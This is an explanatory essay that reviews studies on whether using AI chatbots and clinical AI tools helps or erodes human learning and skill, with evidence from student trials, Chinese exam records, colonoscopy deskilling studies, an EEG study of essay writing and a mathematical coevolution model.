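Students who used GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher on the practice problems than students without AI, and those who used GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. The students then took an exam without AI. The GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI, and Bastani and colleagues think the group had used it as a "crutch". The GPT Tutor group showed no significant deficit on the exam, but no clear improvement either.

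The 17 per cent is a difference in learning between students, not a change from their own earlier scores. It also covers a very short period, since students took the exam in the same 90-minute session as the practice, as Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) point out in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*.

### Learning that lasted a week

An ordinary chatbot can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, studied 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States. Each had up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI. Everyone then took a test without AI, and nearly all came back about a week later to take another test and write another essay, again without AI.

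On the first test, students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. On a second test a week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead, so about three-quarters of the gain had lasted. The first test had five questions and the second had ten, so the advantage was about a third of a question and then half a question. But only about two-thirds of the students with access used AI, and the estimated gain for those who did was 10 points on the first test.

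With the essays, by contrast, access to AI hardly changed quality while students had it, but a week later the same students wrote better unaided essays, with clearer style and more relevant content. The quality of assisted work can therefore understate learning as well as overstate it.

Contractor and Reyes read the students' ChatGPT conversations and found that about half of the users worked with AI, mostly by asking for explanations. These students' test gains lasted. About a third had AI do the work for them, and the improvement in their essays disappeared when they no longer had AI. However, students chose how to use AI, so the difference may exist because more diligent students asked for more explanations.

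Other trials point in both directions:

- Strömberg and colleagues cite a trial in which Harvard physics students learned more in less time with a specially designed AI tutor than in an active class.
- *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a 17 per cent learning gain among people who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT, compared with 1.85 per cent among those who received none.
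- Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, found no overall effect on learning in two laboratory experiments. The result depended on how students used the tool.
- Contractor and Reyes describe a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had an AI assistant did substantially worse on a later test without it.

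Contractor and Reyes also collected estimates from 13 randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Many of these experiments used AI systems with special instructions or restrictions, and some compared AI with another form of teaching, so the average doesn't show what people learn from an ordinary chatbot. Long follow-ups are also rare. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a randomised trial in British mathematics classes, doesn't show whether its immediate gains last.

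### Homework and exams in China

Strömberg and colleagues followed students for much longer, though without random assignment. They had up to 30 months of records for 26,811 students in one Chinese county, who reported in June 2025 when they had started using AI. The researchers compared score changes among these students with score changes among students who never started.

Within about six months of starting, students' homework scores had risen by 18 per cent and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20 per cent. Entrance exam scores fell only after about two years, by 24 per cent for high school and 18 per cent for college.

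These figures suggest that students learned less, not that they forgot what they knew. The monthly exams mostly test recent lessons. Entrance exams also cover lessons from before a student started using AI, which would explain why those scores fell more slowly. About 80 per cent of AI users finished their homework so quickly that AI had probably done it for them, and the losses were concentrated among these students. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little.

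A student who suddenly loses interest in school might start using AI and stop studying at the same time, so AI could be blamed for a drop in exam scores that it didn't cause. But this is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because Strömberg and colleagues report that scores almost never fell this far among students who weren't using AI, even in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone used it.

The effect is still surprisingly large and needs confirmation elsewhere. Strömberg and colleagues consider it comparable to the 17 per cent loss in Turkey, but the two results are far apart in standard deviations. Contractor and Reyes put the Turkish loss at 0.19 standard deviations, while the Chinese loss is 1.4, or about half that when measured against the spread of scores in a single subject.

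Some evidence supports its direction. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. The analysis found that after ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on problems that AI could solve, and later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they remembered.

### Doctors before and after AI

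To show a loss of skill, researchers have to test the same people before and after they use AI. Studies of colonoscopy come closest. In an AI-assisted colonoscopy, the doctor examines the bowel with a camera while software marks possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced the software.

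The share of these colonoscopies in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study had no comparison group, so a change in patients or the time of year could explain part of the fall.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of working with AI, and recorded how often each doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

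| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their rate without AI looked a little higher afterwards than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctors had done the procedures, since some did only a few in the last phase. The experienced doctors showed no significant change at any point.

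The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on AI, since it didn't improve their results, and so lost no skill. The Norwegian study also left out the smallest growths, which a less attentive doctor might be most likely to miss.

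### Essay writing and brain activity

Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions and remembered less of what they had written. *PAUSE* reports that they also felt the least ownership of their essays. Kosmyna's team called the effect "cognitive debt".

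*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants wrote for 20 minutes in each of three sessions over four months. Only 18 returned to switch conditions in a further session, nine of them going from ChatGPT to writing unaided. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that former ChatGPT users remained less engaged when they wrote without it.

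The study doesn't establish a loss of writing skill. Weaker brain connectivity during assisted writing is unsurprising, because the writer has less to do. The session in which participants switched conditions is more relevant to lasting effects, but the nine people who switched to unaided writing are too few to settle the matter. They were also writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the group that never had help had already done so three times, so lack of practice could explain a difference between the groups. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, criticise the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results.

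The next table sorts the measured effects by the three kinds of result and gives the time of the last unaided test.

| People | Work with AI | Unaided, compared with people without AI | Unaided, compared with their own past | Last unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish students, GPT Base | +48% | −17% | – | Same session |
| Turkish students, GPT Tutor | +127% | No significant difference | – | Same session |
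| Middlebury students | Little change in essays | +5.1 points | – | One week later |
| Chinese students | +18% | −20% (monthly exams) | No repeated test | Up to two years or more after starting |
| Polish doctors | – | No comparison group | −6.0 points | Within three months of AI's introduction |
| Norwegian doctors, inexperienced | +7.6 points | No comparison group | No significant change | About two years after joining |
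| Norwegian doctors, experienced | No significant change | No comparison group | No significant change | About one year after joining |

Only the Polish study found a loss compared with people's own past performance, and it has the weakest design in the table. There is better evidence that people learn less when AI does their practice for them.

### A model in which machines change human ability

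None of these studies shows what decades of AI use would do. Jolakoski and colleagues explore this with a mathematical model. It describes fluid intelligence, *X* (reasoning about new problems), and crystallised intelligence, *Y* (acquired knowledge), with two equations:

d*X*/d*t* = *μ*ₓ + *β*ₓ*X* + *β*ₓᵧ*Y*

d*Y*/d*t* = *μ*ᵧ + *β*ᵧ*Y* + *β*ᵧₓ*X*

The left-hand sides are rates of change, and each *μ* is a steady input. *β*ₓ and *β*ᵧ are negative, so each ability fades unless something renews it. The other two coefficients are positive, because knowledge helps people reason and reasoning helps them gain knowledge. Without AI, the two abilities settle at about 88 and 105 on an IQ-type scale. The researchers chose the coefficients to produce levels they considered plausible for a 60-year-old.

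AI then changes the four *β* coefficients. Each one shifts by

*ω* × *R*⁴ ÷ (*R*⁴ + 1)

where *R* is the machine's capability divided by the human's, and *ω* is the largest possible shift, which can be positive or negative. At *R* = 1, AI has half of its maximum effect.

To estimate the present value of *R*, Jolakoski and colleagues started from the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave a frontier model in ten domains, each out of 10:

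1. They assigned reasoning (7), working memory (4) and processing speed (3) to fluid intelligence. The total is 14 out of 30, or 46.7 per cent.
2. They assigned general knowledge (9), reading and writing (10), mathematics (10), long-term memory storage (0) and memory retrieval (4) to crystallised intelligence. The total is 33 out of 50, or 66.0 per cent. They left out vision and hearing.
3. They combined the two with the formula 100 + (*X* + *Y* − 200) ÷ √(2 + 2*r*), where *r* is an assumed correlation of 0.65. This gives 51.92 for the machine, and 95.70 for the human levels of about 88 and 105.
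4. They divided 51.92 by 95.70 to get 0.543.

At that ratio, AI has about 8 per cent of its maximum effect on the human coefficients.

Jolakoski and colleagues call 0.543 "a model calibration rather than a validated psychometric comparison", meaning that it gives the model a starting point but doesn't show that AI has 54 per cent of human intelligence. The machine scores are percentages of what a well-educated adult can do, while the human scores are on an IQ-type scale, and the formula treats both as the same kind of number.

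Even on a shared IQ scale, the ratio would depend on the arbitrary zero. On a scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the two combined scores would be about 18 and 47, a ratio of 0.38. The ratio also depends on the choice of domains. Other assignments give ratios from 0.516 to 0.719, and the highest comes from leaving out the two long-term memory domains, where the AI model did badly. Leaving them out would more than double AI's starting effect on people.

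The model's predictions depend mostly on the *ω* values, which nobody has measured, so it can show which assumptions lead to decline but cannot establish whether people will decline. One set of calculations assumes that AI makes fluid intelligence fade faster but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge. When the helpful effect is weak, fluid intelligence falls by 5.8 points and crystallised intelligence by 4.1. When it is stronger, fluid intelligence falls by 2.1 while crystallised intelligence rises by 3.4, and when it is stronger still, both rise.

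The model also can't show that machines improve faster than people, because it assumes they do. Machine capability changes so quickly in the model that it is always at its current ceiling. That ceiling rises and falls with human ability, so human ability and machine capability affect each other.

### Reporting the rates separately

An employer may care mainly about what staff can do with the tools they have, while someone asking whether people are becoming more intelligent needs their unaided scores. A fair report would include results on the same tasks in the same year for people without AI, people with AI, and AI alone. It would also name the AI system and state how long people had gone without it before the unaided test, since the colonoscopy studies suggest that this may matter.

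Researchers could also separate progress in the tool from progress in using it by keeping an old tool available, as they keep old IQ norms. Suppose people with the best AI of 2026 score 70, and people with the best AI of 2030 score 90. If the 2030 group scores 74 with the 2026 system, 4 points of the rise come from the people and 16 from the better tool. The split could differ if researchers instead gave the new tool to the 2026 group, because some people may benefit more than others from a better tool.

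Machine progress can also affect people's unaided skill. Go professionals improved after AlphaGo, while students who handed their homework to AI seem to have learned less. Suppose a machine is 20 points below people on a shared scale and gains 10 points a year. If people stay the same, the machine catches up in two years. If AI use lowers people's unaided scores by 2 points a year, the machine catches up in 20 months, and if AI tutoring raises them by 2 points a year, it catches up in 30 months, ten months later.

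Better machines don't necessarily have a larger effect on learning. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference in learning outcomes between versions of ChatGPT, even though the newer one reasons better. In China, the estimated exam loss after five months of AI use shrank from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to about 16 per cent in June 2025, perhaps because students or teachers adapted. We therefore can't calculate AI's effect on unaided skill from the rate at which machines improve.

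People also affect how fast machines improve. They write much of the material that AI models learn from, and they design the models and the tests. If AI makes researchers more productive, machines may improve faster even if the researchers' unaided ability stays the same.

People unaffected by AI are also becoming harder to find. By June 2025, about 80 per cent of the Chinese students reported using AI. At Middlebury, a detector classified 12.8 per cent of the text from the group not allowed to use AI as machine-written, although some of this was probably a false alarm. A test without AI shows what people can do unaided that day, but their scores still reflect years of learning with AI.
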